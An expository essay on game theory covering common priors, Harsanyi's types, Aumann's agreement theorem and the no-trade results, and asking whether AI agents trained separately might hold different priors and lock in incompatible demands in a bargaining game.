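# AI agents with different priors and the risk of incompatible commitments

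## Priors, types and commitments in game theory

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. The parties, called players, may be people, firms, states or computer programs. Players are often unsure of something that matters, such as what another player wants. The standard models give each player a probability for every possibility. They nearly always include the assumption that all the players began with the same probabilities, and that these differ now only because the players have seen different things. Economists call this the common prior assumption.

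AI agents give a new reason to examine the assumption that players share a common prior. Different developers build them, on different data and by different methods, so two agents that meet in a negotiation may have different priors. If each agent can bind itself to a demand, and each is confident that the other will give way, both may commit to demands that together exceed what there is to divide, in which case both lose what they were negotiating over.

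### Bayes' rule

A prior is the probability an agent gives to a hypothesis before taking some body of evidence into account. A posterior is the probability it gives afterwards. Bayes' rule, which goes back to a posthumous essay by the eighteenth-century cleric Thomas Bayes, connects the two. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, one form of the rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) is:

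P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / [P(H) × P(E given H) + P(not H) × P(E given not H)]

Here P(H) is the prior, P(H given E) is the posterior, and P(E given H) is the likelihood, which measures how strongly the hypothesis predicts the evidence.

Suppose an agent is about to negotiate with a stranger and gives a 10% prior to the hypothesis that the stranger is stubborn. The stranger opens with a curt message. Suppose also that stubborn negotiators open that way 60% of the time and others 20% of the time. The agent's posterior is then 0.10 × 0.60 divided by (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20), which is 0.06/0.24, or 25%. A second agent reads the same message and agrees about the 60% and the 20%, but started with a prior of 5%. Its posterior is 0.03/0.22, or about 14%. The message tripled the odds of stubbornness for both agents, and neither made an error, so they disagree only because their priors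 differed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, in general, when people agree on how well each hypothesis predicts the data, any dispute about what the data show comes from their unconditional probabilities.

A probability is a prior only relative to a body of evidence. The first agent's 25% will be its prior when the next message arrives. Two agents can therefore have different priors harmlessly, because one has read more messages. The heterogeneous priors that matter here are probabilities that differ even before the agents receive different information.

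### Beliefs about beliefs

Formally, a game consists of a list of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff function for each player, which assigns a number to every outcome based on how much that player values it. The best-known prediction for a game is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player would gain by being the only one to switch. In a game of complete information, every player knows the whole description of the game, including the other players' payoffs. Until the 1960s, game theorists studied almost exclusively games of complete information.

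Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, traced this neglect to an infinite regress of beliefs. For example, suppose two firms compete on price and neither knows the other's costs. The first firm's best price depends on the second firm's costs, so it needs a belief about them. But the second firm's price will depend on what it believes about the first firm's costs, so the first firm also needs a belief about that belief, then a belief about what the second firm believes about that one, and so on without end. Each higher level is a probability distribution over the possible distributions at the level below. The number of beliefs also grows with the number of players. In a five-player game, each player needs four first-order beliefs, one about each rival's payoffs, and sixteen second-order beliefs.

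Common knowledge involves the same kind of regress. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on at every level. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), each student in a class knows that the instructor will be late, but this isn't common knowledge because each may think that nobody else knows. It becomes common knowledge once one student says it aloud.

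The difference can change what people do, as an old puzzle in the same entry shows. Two diners at a picnic have sauce on their faces, and each can see the other's face but not their own. The cook announces that at least one person is messy, then rings a bell repeatedly until the messy diners wipe their faces. Everyone had already seen a messy face, so the announcement gave nobody a new fact about the sauce. Yet both messy diners wipe their faces at the second ring. Each reasons that if their own face were clean, the other would have seen only clean faces and wiped at the first ring. Without the announcement, neither could have worked out that their own face was messy.

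### Harsanyi's types

Harsanyi avoided the regress by combining everything private to a player into a single object, the player's type. According to Econlib's summary, a type represents a possible set of preferences together with the probabilities the player places on the other players' types. Because those other types include probabilities of their own, each type implicitly contains the endless series of beliefs, so nobody has to write it out.

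Before play begins, each player receives a type drawn at random from one joint probability distribution. All the players know this distribution, but each sees only its own type. Each then uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely the others' types are, given its own.

A small example shows how much this saves. Suppose each firm's costs are either low or high, and the lottery assigns probability 0.4 to both having low costs, 0.4 to both having high costs, and 0.1 to each of the two mixed cases. The costs might be correlated because the firms buy the same raw material. A firm that learns its own costs are low believes there is an 80% chance that its rival's are low too. The same four probabilities determine its second-order beliefs. It believes there is an 80% chance that its rival has low costs and gives an 80% chance to the firm's own costs being low, and a 20% chance that its rival has high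 costs and gives only a 20% chance to the firm's own costs being low. All higher-order beliefs follow in the same way.

The new game has complete information because every player knows its rules, including the odds of the lottery. The players don't know the full outcome of the draw, much as card players know the deck but not each other's hands, and game theorists already had methods for analyzing such games. The lottery can be hypothetical. Harsanyi offered it as a schematic picture of the social process that produced the players, as it would look to an observer who had all the information the players share and none of their private information.

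A strategy in such a game assigns an action to each type the player might be. For example, a firm might set one price if its costs are low and another if they are high. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every type maximizes its expected payoff given the other players' strategies and its beliefs about their types.

Harsanyi could replace the original game with the lottery only if the players' beliefs all match the conditional probabilities of the same joint distribution. Beliefs that fail this condition are easy to construct. In *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, Lipman (2003) imagines an asset worth either 1 or 2. Its owner believes the lower value has a probability of 2/3, while a possible buyer believes it has a probability of 1/3. Neither has any private information, and their beliefs are common knowledge. The owner expects the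 asset to be worth 4/3 and the buyer expects 5/3, so both would be glad to trade at 3/2. These beliefs can't come from a common prior, because two players who shared a prior and had no private information would assign the same probability to the lower value.

It can be hard to detect that players lack a common prior. Lipman proved that, in models with finitely many states, if players with different priors agree on what is possible, then for any finite number of levels of belief about belief, there are other players who share a prior and whose beliefs match theirs at all those levels. So a disagreement about the asset could still come from different information rather than different priors, even if both sides know about it, and know that they know about it, to the hundredth level. Only the complete, infinite series of beliefs determines whether the players share a prior.

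### Commitment and the demand game

A commitment is an act by which a player gives up its later freedom to choose. The philosopher David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens at different times, an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy analyses as a game. Each needs the other's help with the harvest. But once the first farmer's corn is harvested, that farmer has nothing to gain by returning the favour. The second farmer foresees this, so neither helps. A binding promise would have left both better off. In a dispute over how to divide something, a player can also use a commitment to gain at the other's expense, by binding itself to demand a large share and leaving the other to choose between the remainder and nothing.

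Some agents may not need to make a separate commitment. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best from its prior, whatever it later observes, so it is committed from the start to that policy, including any demands it contains.

The rest of this discussion uses a small game in which two agents divide a resource worth 10. Each agent must either lock in a demand for 6 or stay flexible, before seeing what the other has done. If only one locks in, it gets 6 and the flexible agent gets the remaining 4. If both stay flexible, they split the resource evenly. If both lock in, their demands add up to 12, so they can't reach an agreement and both get nothing. The demand for 60% echoes an example in a 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems.

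| | Second agent locks | Second agent stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent locks** | 0, 0 | 6, 4 |
| **First agent stays flexible** | 4, 6 | 5, 5 |

(The first number in each cell is the first agent's payoff.)

Let q be the probability an agent assigns to the other agent locking. If it locks, it gets 6 when the other is flexible and 0 when the other locks, so it expects 6(1 − q). If it stays flexible, it gets 4 when the other locks and 5 when the other is flexible, so it expects 4q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − q. The agent therefore locks when 6(1 − q) > 5 − q, which means q < 1/5. At q = 1/5, it expects 4.8 either way.

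The two negotiators who read the curt message fall on opposite sides of this threshold. If stubborn strangers lock and others do not, the agent at 25% stays flexible and the agent at 14% locks, even though both read the same message.

The threshold depends on the payoffs and, perhaps surprisingly, rises with the locked demand. If that demand were 8, a flexible agent would keep only 2 against a locked opponent, so locking would pay at any q below 3/5.

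If each agent knows what the other will do, the game has two equilibria without randomizing. In each, one agent locks and the other gives way, and each agent prefers the equilibrium in which it locks. In a third equilibrium, each agent locks at random one time in five, so they clash one time in 25.

A shared prior limits how often the agents can clash, whatever private information they have about each other's plans, as long as each does what is best by its own beliefs. Harsanyi's lottery can be treated as a large number of equally likely draws. Among the draws in which the first agent locks, the second can lock in at most one out of five, because otherwise the first would sometimes be locking against its own interest. So for every draw in which both lock, there are at least four in which only the first locks and, by the same reasoning, at least four in which only the second locks. Clashes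 therefore make up at most one draw in nine.

Without a shared prior, the ceiling disappears. Suppose each agent is 90% sure that the other will stay flexible, because each thinks the other expects *it* to lock. Each then locks, for an expected payoff of 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, and both get nothing. Both calculated correctly, but they started from different beliefs about which of them would yield, and those beliefs need not come from a lottery known to both.

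Harsanyi (1968), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III*, recognised that players' beliefs might not fit a single distribution. He recommended a model with one shared distribution unless there were special reasons against it, and showed that the theory could be extended to cases without one. Kojevnikov and Song (2025), in *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors*, proved that Bayesian equilibria exist under broad conditions even when players' beliefs are mutually inconsistent, though this does not settle whether agents with different priors would reach one. Economists have mostly kept the shared prior, and Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why they let people have different utilities but were so unwilling to let them have different probabilities. For agents that can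 lock in their demands, it matters a good deal whether their probabilities come from one shared prior.

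## The case that rational agents share one prior

Harsanyi recommended the shared lottery as the normal way to model a game. The game theorist Robert Aumann came to defend the stronger claim that rational agents should differ in belief only because they have different information. Economists call this the Harsanyi doctrine. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Aumann reported Harsanyi's argument that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities.

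Suppose two agents have the same information about a stranger and reason without error, yet one puts the chance that the stranger is stubborn at 10% and the other at 5%. If the first agent defends its estimate by citing strangers it met earlier, those meetings are information that would also change the other agent's estimate if it knew about them. Once the two have shared all such reasons, an agent that still prefers 10% to 5% can't give a reason for its preference, even to itself.

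The doctrine is less extreme than it sounds, because it defines information broadly. Information includes a person's upbringing and schooling and, presumably, the documents on which a developer trains an AI system. The doctrine therefore allows two systems to enter a negotiation with different beliefs because they learned from different documents. It implies only that they would agree if each system also learned what the other had learned.

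Philosophers discuss a similar idea, the Uniqueness Thesis, on which a body of evidence permits only one fully rational attitude to any proposition. In the Bayesian version that Lederman discusses in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, there is one correct prior, and a rational agent's confidence in anything is that prior's probability given the agent's evidence. Nobody has written this prior down, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to build agents that have it. Lederman defends the thesis against one objection but admits to not knowing what the rational prior is or whether there is one.

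Much of game theory depends on the doctrine that rational agents share one prior. In a correlated equilibrium, the players share a probability distribution over their joint actions, and no player gains by deviating after learning their own part. Aumann argued in 1987 that Bayesian rational players will play a correlated equilibrium, and Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, points out that this argument needs a common prior. The maximum of one clash in nine in the demand game applies to correlated equilibria, so it also depends on a common prior.

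### Aumann's agreement theorem

Aumann's 1976 theorem is the best-known consequence of the doctrine that rational agents share one prior. Aumann showed that people with the same prior cannot "agree to disagree": if their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal, even if the people have quite different information.

The proof models knowledge using a list of possible states of the world, each of which settles every relevant question. An agent's information divides these states into groups, called cells. The agent learns which cell contains the true state but can't tell the states within that cell apart. The agent's posterior for an event is the share of that cell's prior probability that belongs to states in the event.

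A fact is common knowledge between two agents exactly when it holds in every state of a set P. This set contains the true state, every state the first agent can't distinguish from it, every state the second agent can't distinguish from any of those, and so on, alternating between the agents until no new states are added. P therefore consists of whole cells of each agent's partition.

Let A be the event in question, and suppose it is common knowledge that the first agent's posterior for A is q₁ and the second agent's is q₂.

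1. Since q₁ is common knowledge, the first agent has the posterior q₁ in every one of its cells inside P.
2. In each of those cells, then, the prior probability of the part that lies in A is q₁ times the prior probability of the cell.
3. Adding up the cells, the prior probability of A and P together is q₁ times the prior probability of P.
4. The same steps for the second agent show that this probability is also q₂ times the prior probability of P.
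5. Therefore q₁ = q₂.

The proof uses the common prior only at the end. If each agent had its own prior, the sums would give q₁ as the first agent's prior probability of A given P and q₂ as the second agent's, and these could be any two probabilities.

Aumann published the result "with some diffidence" because the mathematics is trivial once the framework is in place. But Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis recall in *Rational Dialogues* (2023) that when they came across the paper in 1977, neither they nor their adviser, the economist Kenneth Arrow, could believe its conclusion.

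Two agents with the same prior can still disagree when each knows the other's posterior. Aumann gave an example with four equally likely states, a, b, c and d. The first agent can tell only whether the state is in {a, b} or {c, d}, and the second only whether it is in {a, b, c} or {d}. The event is {a, d} and the true state is a, so the first agent's posterior is 1/2 and the second agent's is 1/3. Each knows the other's posterior. But the second agent can't exclude c, and at c the first agent would not know whether the second agent's posterior was 1/3 or 1. The disagreement can therefore persist because the second agent can't be sure that the first agent knows its posterior.

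### Reaching agreement by talking

Aumann also suggested how agents might come to agree. In his example, two people start by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely, and each privately sees one toss. The one who sees heads gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the next toss, and the one who sees tails gives it 1/3. When they announce these numbers, each can infer what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other saw, a report of 2/3 might come from one toss or from four, and one exchange may not be enough for them to agree. Aumann concluded that they would keep announcing revised numbers until the numbers matched.

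John Geanakoplos and Heracles Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that such exchanges always end in agreement if there are finitely many states. According to *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), they always take fewer steps than the total number of cells in the two agents' partitions.

Let A be the event {3, 4}. The first agent's cells are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}, and the second agent's are {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9}. The true state is 1, and the agents take turns announcing their probability for A.

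| Speaker | Announcement with a shared prior | Announcement if the second agent's prior gives state 3 double weight | States that the announcement excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 1/3 | 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 |
| Second agent | 1/2 | 3/5 | 5, 6 |
| First agent | 1/3 | 1/3 | 4 |
| Second agent | 1/3 | 1/2 | none |

With a shared prior, the first agent knows that the state is 1, 2 or 3, and one of those is in A, so it announces a probability of 1/3. It would have announced 0 at states 7, 8 and 9, so both agents can now exclude them. The second agent knows that the state is 1, 2, 3 or 4 and announces 1/2. It would have announced 0 at states 5 and 6, so those are excluded as well. The first agent then repeats 1/3. At state 4 it would by then have been certain of A and announced 1, so the second agent can exclude state 4 and lower its probability to 1/3.

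The agents end up with the same beliefs because, as *No Trade Under Verifiable Information* (2025) observes, a prior that is common before an announcement is still common afterwards, as long as everyone uses Bayes' rule.

Now suppose that the second agent's prior gives state 3 twice the weight of any other state, and that both agents know this. They rule out the same states at the same steps as before. By the end, both know only that the state is 1, 2 or 3. The first agent gives A a probability of 1/3. The second counts state 3 twice, so it gives A a probability of 2/4, or 1/2. They can go on repeating these different probabilities for ever, even though they have pooled all their information.

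A gap of that size can change what an agent does. Suppose A is the event that a third party will lock in its demand, and each of our two agents must decide whether to lock in a demand for 7 against that party. By the earlier reasoning about the demand game, locking in is the better choice when the probability of meeting a locked opponent is below 2/5. The agent that assigns A a probability of 1/3 therefore locks in its demand, while the agent that assigns it 1/2 stays flexible, although both have the same information.

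Agents can agree without having pooled what they know. A forum review of the 1982 paper *We Can't Disagree Forever* gives an example in which Alice and Bob each roll a fair die in private. Whatever they roll, both give a probability of 1/6 that the dice match, and this is common knowledge. Announcing their probabilities would teach them nothing, but if each named their roll, they would know whether the dice match. The review also shows that people who already agree can sometimes learn from hearing each other's probabilities. Two people each see one of two flips of a coin that is biased 90% towards either heads or tails, and neither knows whether they saw the same flip. If both see heads, both start at 90% for a heads-biased coin, but once one of them announces this, the other moves to about 94%.

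It is also hard to tell from a conversation whether the speakers share a prior. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 2023 that almost any finite exchange of probabilities could be the opening of a dialogue between two Bayesians who share one. In one of their examples, the speakers say 1/4 four times in a row and then both jump to 3/4. Each repetition after the first rules out states in which the speaker would have announced 0 or 1, until the remaining states support 3/4. The only impossible exchange is one in which a speaker expresses complete certainty and the other doesn't accept it at once. A transcript in which two agents keep disagreeing therefore doesn't show that their priors differ. Lipman's result supports a similar conclusion for any finite number of levels of belief about belief.

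### What each agent must know about the other

Aumann saw that the theorem might count against the doctrine, since people who respect each other's opinions plainly disagree. He didn't think this evidence was conclusive, because people may suspect each other of systematic errors, such as the biases that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had documented. Morris later made such disagreement a central argument for personal priors.

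Lederman shows that even unfounded suspicion of this kind is enough to make the theorem's conclusion fail. The proof assumes that the agents share a prior and update correctly, and also that they have common knowledge of four things: which prior they share, that each updates by Bayes' rule, that an agent who knows something knows that it knows it, and that they update only on truths. Lederman relaxes these four common-knowledge assumptions one at a time and produces a disagreement in each case.

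In one example, two agents called Evens and Odds each estimate the probability that the true state, one of six numbered 1 to 6, is even. Evens learns which of the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6} contains the state, and always answers 1/2. Odds learns only whether the state is in the lower or upper half. When the state is in the lower half, both agents have a prior that treats all six states as equally likely, and Odds answers 1/3. If the state had been in the upper half, Odds would have had a different prior, with state 5 four times as likely as any other, and would still have answered 1/3.

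The true state is 1. The two agents share a prior and update correctly, and their answers are common knowledge, but they answer 1/2 and 1/3. If Odds had the same prior as Evens in every state, Odds would have answered 2/3 in the upper half, so an answer of 1/3 would have revealed that the state was in the lower half. The answer is uninformative because Odds could have had a different prior, even though Odds has the same prior as Evens in the true state.

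Doubts about competence work in the same way. Arnheim and Diotima have common knowledge of a uniform prior over six states. Diotima updates correctly in the actual state, but in other states she would have made a mistake and announced the same number. Arnheim therefore can't infer as much from her number as if she were known to be reliable. The two settle at 1/3 and 1/2.

Lederman uses these cases to defend the idea of a single rational prior, since scientists and jurors who argue for years without agreeing might still share one. But the cases also make the doctrine less useful for predicting agents' behavior. Two AI agents from different developers could have identical priors and still fail to agree, because neither can establish that the other has that prior and updates on it properly. Copies of a single model come closest to meeting the conditions for agreement.

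Some evidence suggests that agreement is less fragile than this. In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, the economist Robin Hanson describes a related result about foreseeable disagreement. Suppose you estimate some quantity and tell someone whether you expect their later estimate to be higher or lower than yours. If you are both Bayesians with a common prior, you can't expect a gap to remain, because they will take what you said into account. Hanson writes that this holds almost exactly in many cases where the usual assumptions are slightly weakened, but not when priors differ greatly.

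Other work relaxes the conditions of the agreement theorem. Strict common knowledge is unattainable if messages take an uncertain time to arrive, but *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) proposes a modified definition under which the theorem still holds. *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement* (2026) proves an agreement theorem without a common prior. In one of its examples, one agent's prior puts all its weight on states a and b, and the other's on c and d. Both would still treat a and b as equally likely if they learned that one of the two was true, and they agree when both are certain of that. Agents can therefore agree without identical priors if their conditional probabilities match on the question they come to face.

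### No trade on differences of opinion

A shared prior also rules out trade based only on differences of opinion. The economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved this no-trade theorem in 1982. In Lipman's example of the asset worth 1 or 2, an owner and a buyer with different priors were both glad to trade at 3/2. With a shared prior, the buyer would have to ask why the owner was willing to sell. Any private information that made the owner eager to sell would be bad news about the asset, so the buyer would lower its estimate.

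The proof for a simple bet reuses Aumann's addition step. Let f be the amount that the second agent pays the first in each state, negative when the first pays the second. Suppose it is common knowledge that both expect to gain. The first agent then expects f to be positive in every one of its cells inside P, so the average of f over P is positive. The second agent expects f to be negative in every one of its cells inside P, so the average is negative. This is a contradiction, because agents with the same prior calculate the same average, so it can't be common knowledge that both expect to gain.

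Milgrom and Stokey's version covers trade more generally, for agents who don't seek risk and had no reason to trade before they received their private information. People with a common prior may still trade because one of them needs cash or wants insurance.

*Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* (Hellman and Pintér, 2024) traces several proofs that, with finitely many states, agents' posteriors could have come from a common prior if and only if there is no bet that all of them would always want to accept. Two agents whose posteriors could not have come from a common prior can therefore be exploited as a pair. A middleman could buy the asset from the owner at 1.4, sell it to the buyer at 1.6, and make 0.2 whatever it turned out to be worth.

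This resembles the standard argument that an agent with inconsistent probabilities is irrational because a bookmaker could take its money for certain. In that argument, the sure loss is a sign that something is wrong with the agent's beliefs. Here, the owner and the buyer each accept only a trade they expect to gain from, and it is much less clear that two agents with separate interests should care about their combined balance.

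### Whether there was ever a prior stage

Aumann wrote in 1987 that equilibrium is an unavoidable consequence of taking the Bayesian view of the world. In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, Gul (1998) asked what a common prior could describe. Gul considered two readings of the model behind Aumann's claim and rejected the claim under both.

On one reading, the states are only a device for writing down what the agents now believe about the world and about each other, and all but one of them are fictitious. The agents never assigned probabilities to these fictitious states before receiving any information, so there was no prior stage at which they could have agreed. On the other reading, the prior stage was real. Gul objected that this reading is distinctively un-Bayesian. It requires the agents to have had beliefs about their own future actions, and the assumption that they all began with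 the same probabilities still needs a defence.

Aumann replied the same year and stood by the principle that differences in probabilities "should reflect differences in information only". Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, instead tried to interpret the assumption in terms of present beliefs alone.

In an example of Gul's, one person knows whether it is raining. Another doesn't, and gives rain a probability of either 0.4 or 0.5. Whether or not it is raining, the first person thinks these two probabilities are equally likely to be the one the second person holds. All of this is common knowledge. Aumann's theorem reveals no disagreement here, because there is no uncertain event for which both people's probabilities are common knowledge. Even so, their beliefs can't have come from one prior. If they had, the 0.4 and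 0.5 cases would be equally likely when it rains and equally likely when it is dry. Rain would then be just as likely in one case as in the other, so the second person could not rationally give it different probabilities in the two.

Bonanno and Nehring bring the disagreement into the open with a ticket whose payout depends on both the weather and the second person's probability for rain:

| | Second person says 0.4 | Second person says 0.5 |
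|---|---|---|
| **Rain** | 0 | 0.22 |
| **No rain** | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The first person always expects the ticket to pay 0.11, and the second always expects 0.12. Both facts are common knowledge, so the two agree to disagree, though about an average rather than the probability of an event. A price of 0.115 would suit them both. Bonanno and Nehring show that, for two people, having no open disagreement of this general kind is equivalent to a weak form of the common prior assumption. They add conditions on mistaken beliefs to get a stronger form. Their definition does not refer to an earlier stage.

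Hellman and Pintér likewise work backwards from posteriors. In their example with five states, one player's cells are {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}. That player's prior gives 1/6 to each of the first three states and 1/4 to each of the other two, while the other player's prior gives 1/5 to every state. The priors differ only in how they divide weight between the first player's cells. That difference disappears once the first player learns which cell contains the true state, so the two players behave exactly as if they had shared a prior.

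These replies answer the charge that the assumption is meaningless, but they don't give agents a reason to satisfy it. If having a common prior just means having no open disagreements of any kind, it can't also be the reason to expect agents to have none.

### The argument from the origin of priors

Hanson published an argument for common priors in 2006 and restated it in 2018 in *Rationality Requires Common Priors*. An agent's prior must have come from somewhere, and not every origin deserves the agent's trust. For example, if you learned that someone had used a brain probe to change your prior at random a few minutes ago, you would want to undo the change.

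The standard models have no room for such thoughts, since they treat every agent's prior as fixed and known to all. Hanson therefore adds an earlier layer. A pre-prior is a probability distribution over combinations of ordinary events and assignments of priors to agents, and represents what an agent would believe before learning which prior it or anyone else had. Hanson then proposes a condition called pre-rationality. For any event E, agent i's pre-prior and prior should satisfy

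pre-priorᵢ(E given that the agents' priors are p₁, …, pₙ) = pᵢ(E)

The right-hand side contains only agent i's own prior. So given its own prior, the agent learns nothing more about E from the other agents' priors. An agent that keeps a different prior from everyone else's must believe that its own was connected to the truth in a way that the others' were not. Hanson summarises this as the belief that "my prior had special origins", which is hard to reconcile with the ordinary inheritance of genes or culture.

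One of the agents gives a stranger a 10% chance of being stubborn, and the other gives 5%. Suppose the first agent thinks a coin toss unrelated to strangers decided which of them got which figure. Its pre-prior must then give stubbornness the same probability however the coin landed. But pre-rationality would require that probability to be 10% if the agent got the higher figure and 5% if it got the lower one. These requirements conflict, so an agent that thinks such a toss set its prior can't rationally accept whatever figure the toss gave it.

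An AI system could know a great deal about where its prior came from. It might know that a different random seed or different training data would have given it something like the other agent's prior. Its developer selected for models that predict well, so its prior is not purely a product of chance, but the other agent's developer did the same. If both training runs produced priors that are accurate to some degree, the other agent's 5% is evidence, and the first agent should move towards it. To stay at 10%, the first agent would have to think that the other run captured nothing that its own had missed. Better training data could justify some confidence of that kind, but the difference in data is itself information that both agents could take into account.

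The argument's weak point is the pre-prior. Pre-rationality ties each agent's prior to its own pre-prior but doesn't require agents to share a pre-prior. Two agents could each satisfy the condition and still disagree, because they started with different views about which kinds of training are reliable. An AI's views on that subject also come from its training. Gul's question also applies here, since an untrained network has random weights and no beliefs that could serve as a pre-prior.

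The argument doesn't prove that separately trained agents must share a prior, but it does give an agent a reason to question its own. Two agents might each lock in a demand because each is 90% sure that the other will give way. If one of them learns that the other's training produced the same confidence in the opposite outcome, it has no good grounds for staying at 90%, or for locking in its demand on that basis, unless it has some reason to think that its own training got the matter right.

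## The case that priors are personal, and what game theory loses without a common one

Hanson's argument requires an agent to explain why its own prior deserves trust. The theory of rational choice that most economists learn, which the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954, requires no such explanation. It starts from an agent's preferences among acts whose results depend on facts the agent doesn't know, such as bets on tomorrow's weather. Savage proved that if those preferences satisfy seven axioms, the agent chooses as if it were assigning a utility to each result and a probability to each possible state of the world, and maximizing expected utility. Hédoin explains that the utilities and probabilities are derived together from the same preferences. The axioms require each agent to be consistent with itself, but they don't compare one agent with another. Morris (1997), in *Risk,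 Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, comments that the theory does not encourage anyone to ask where the probabilities come from.

Morris asks why economists treat only utilities as personal, a question he took almost word for word from Aumann's *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987). Aumann's answer was that it makes no sense to call a taste biased, whereas people criticise each other's probabilities for wishful thinking. They also ask experts for advice on probabilities, but not on what to like. That seems right, but it shows only that some probabilities are better than others, and several different priors could still be equally good.

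Savage is hard to place on either side. He wanted to keep optimism and pessimism out of judgments of probability, and liked to point out that all reasonable priors lead to similar conclusions after enough observations. But as far as Aumann knew, Savage never dealt formally with more than one decision maker. Aumann thought Savage might have accepted the common prior as a further axiom, under which cautious agents with the same information never bet against each other.

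### Morris's replies to the usual defences

Many economists feel that rationality requires a common prior. In *Speculative Investor Behavior and Learning*, Morris (1995) replies with an example of two traders and an asset that nobody has traded before. In each period the asset pays a dollar or nothing, with a fixed but unknown chance of paying. The first trader treats every chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After s payments in t periods, this trader's probability for a payment in the next period is (s + 1)/(t + 2). The second trader uses a prior that the statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed in 1946 for cases of ignorance. It gives more weight to chances near 0 and 1, and this trader's probability is (s + ½)/(t + 1). Both traders begin at 1/2 and have the same information. Morris found it extremely hard to think of any criterion that would require them to share a prior.

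These two priors can lead to different choices in the demand game. Suppose a developer releases a new kind of agent, and nobody knows how often it locks in a demand. Two other agents have watched it negotiate twice, and it stayed flexible both times. The agent that started with the uniform prior now gives it a 1/4 chance of locking next time, while the agent with Jeffreys's prior gives it a 1/6 chance. Locking against it is the better choice only if that chance is below 1/5, so the agent with Jeffreys's prior locks and the other stays flexible.

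Hanson thinks each trader should treat the other's prior as evidence about the truth. Morris had already considered a similar suggestion, that each should assume the other knows something. This would make sense if a stable process generated new assets, because one trader might have learned more about that process. But if each new asset is unlike the ones before it, neither trader can have learned anything relevant from earlier ones. This objection works only for matters without precedent, whereas AI systems can learn from a long record of how people bargain.

 

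Another defence is that experience has already removed people's initial differences. Morris answers that new kinds of event keep appearing, such as the listing of a new company's shares. In Morris's model, with the two priors above and an interest rate of 5%, the new asset sells for 8% more than either trader thinks its payments are worth, because whoever holds it can hope to resell it after a run of results that leaves the other trader more optimistic. Morris cites data from the finance researcher Jay Ritter, who found that newly listed shares trailed the market by an average of 17% over their first three years. The shortfall was 34% for companies less than a year old and 4% for those more than twenty years old. This fits the idea that priors matter most where there is least experience, although investors' mistakes could produce the same pattern.

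Economists also object that anything can happen once priors differ. Morris calls this a double standard, because economists let utilities and information vary freely and still expect to learn something from their models. The share model yields a definite prediction for a wide range of priors. The price exceeds every trader's own valuation unless one trader is always the most optimistic. But the objection is stronger in the demand game.

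### How often agents with a common prior can clash

Aumann proved in 1987 that if players share a prior and their rationality is common knowledge, the probabilities of the different combinations of their actions form a correlated equilibrium. His model uses a list of possible states, as in the agreement theorem, but each state also specifies what every player does. A player knows its own action but may not know the others'. Common knowledge of rationality here means that in every state, each player's action maximizes its expected payoff given what it knows.

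The proof is short. Within each of its cells, a player can't raise its expected payoff by switching to another action. It therefore can't gain on average across the cells from any rule for when to switch, which is the condition for a correlated equilibrium. The proof requires a common prior because all the players' averages must use the same probabilities.

The earlier limit of one clash in nine in the demand game follows from this condition. Let a be the probability that both agents lock, b that only the first locks, and c that only the second locks. In the states where the first agent locks, locking must bring it at least as much as staying flexible would:

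6b ≥ 4a + 5b, which means b ≥ 4a.

Likewise c ≥ 4a, so a is at most 1/9. The agents reach this maximum when b and c are both 4/9. A flexible agent then knows that the other is locking, and it prefers 4 to nothing.

| | Both lock | Exactly one locks | Neither locks | Payoff each agent expects | Average payoff each agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A coin toss that both see decides who locks** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
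| **Each locks at random one time in five** | 1/25 | 8/25 | 16/25 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| **Most clashes possible with a common prior** | 1/9 | 8/9 | 0 | 4.44 | 4.44 |
| **Separate priors, each sure the other will yield** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

(The averages in the first three rows assume that the shared prior matches how often each outcome occurs.)

The limit depends on how much the agents demand. If each can lock in a demand for D, where D is between 5 and 10, the same steps give a maximum clash probability of (D − 5)/(15 − D). The maximum is 1/4 for a demand of 7 and 3/7 for a demand of 8. It approaches 1 as the demand approaches the whole resource, so a common prior gives little protection when agents can make extreme demands.

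### What remains without a common prior

Without a common prior, two agents that are each sure the other will yield can clash every time, even if each thinks the other is rational.

Both actions in the demand game are rationalizable. An agent does best to lock if it expects the other to stay flexible, and to stay flexible if it expects the other to lock. It can therefore justify either action by a belief about what the other will do, justify the other's action by a belief the other might hold, and so on, without ever assuming that anyone chooses irrationally.

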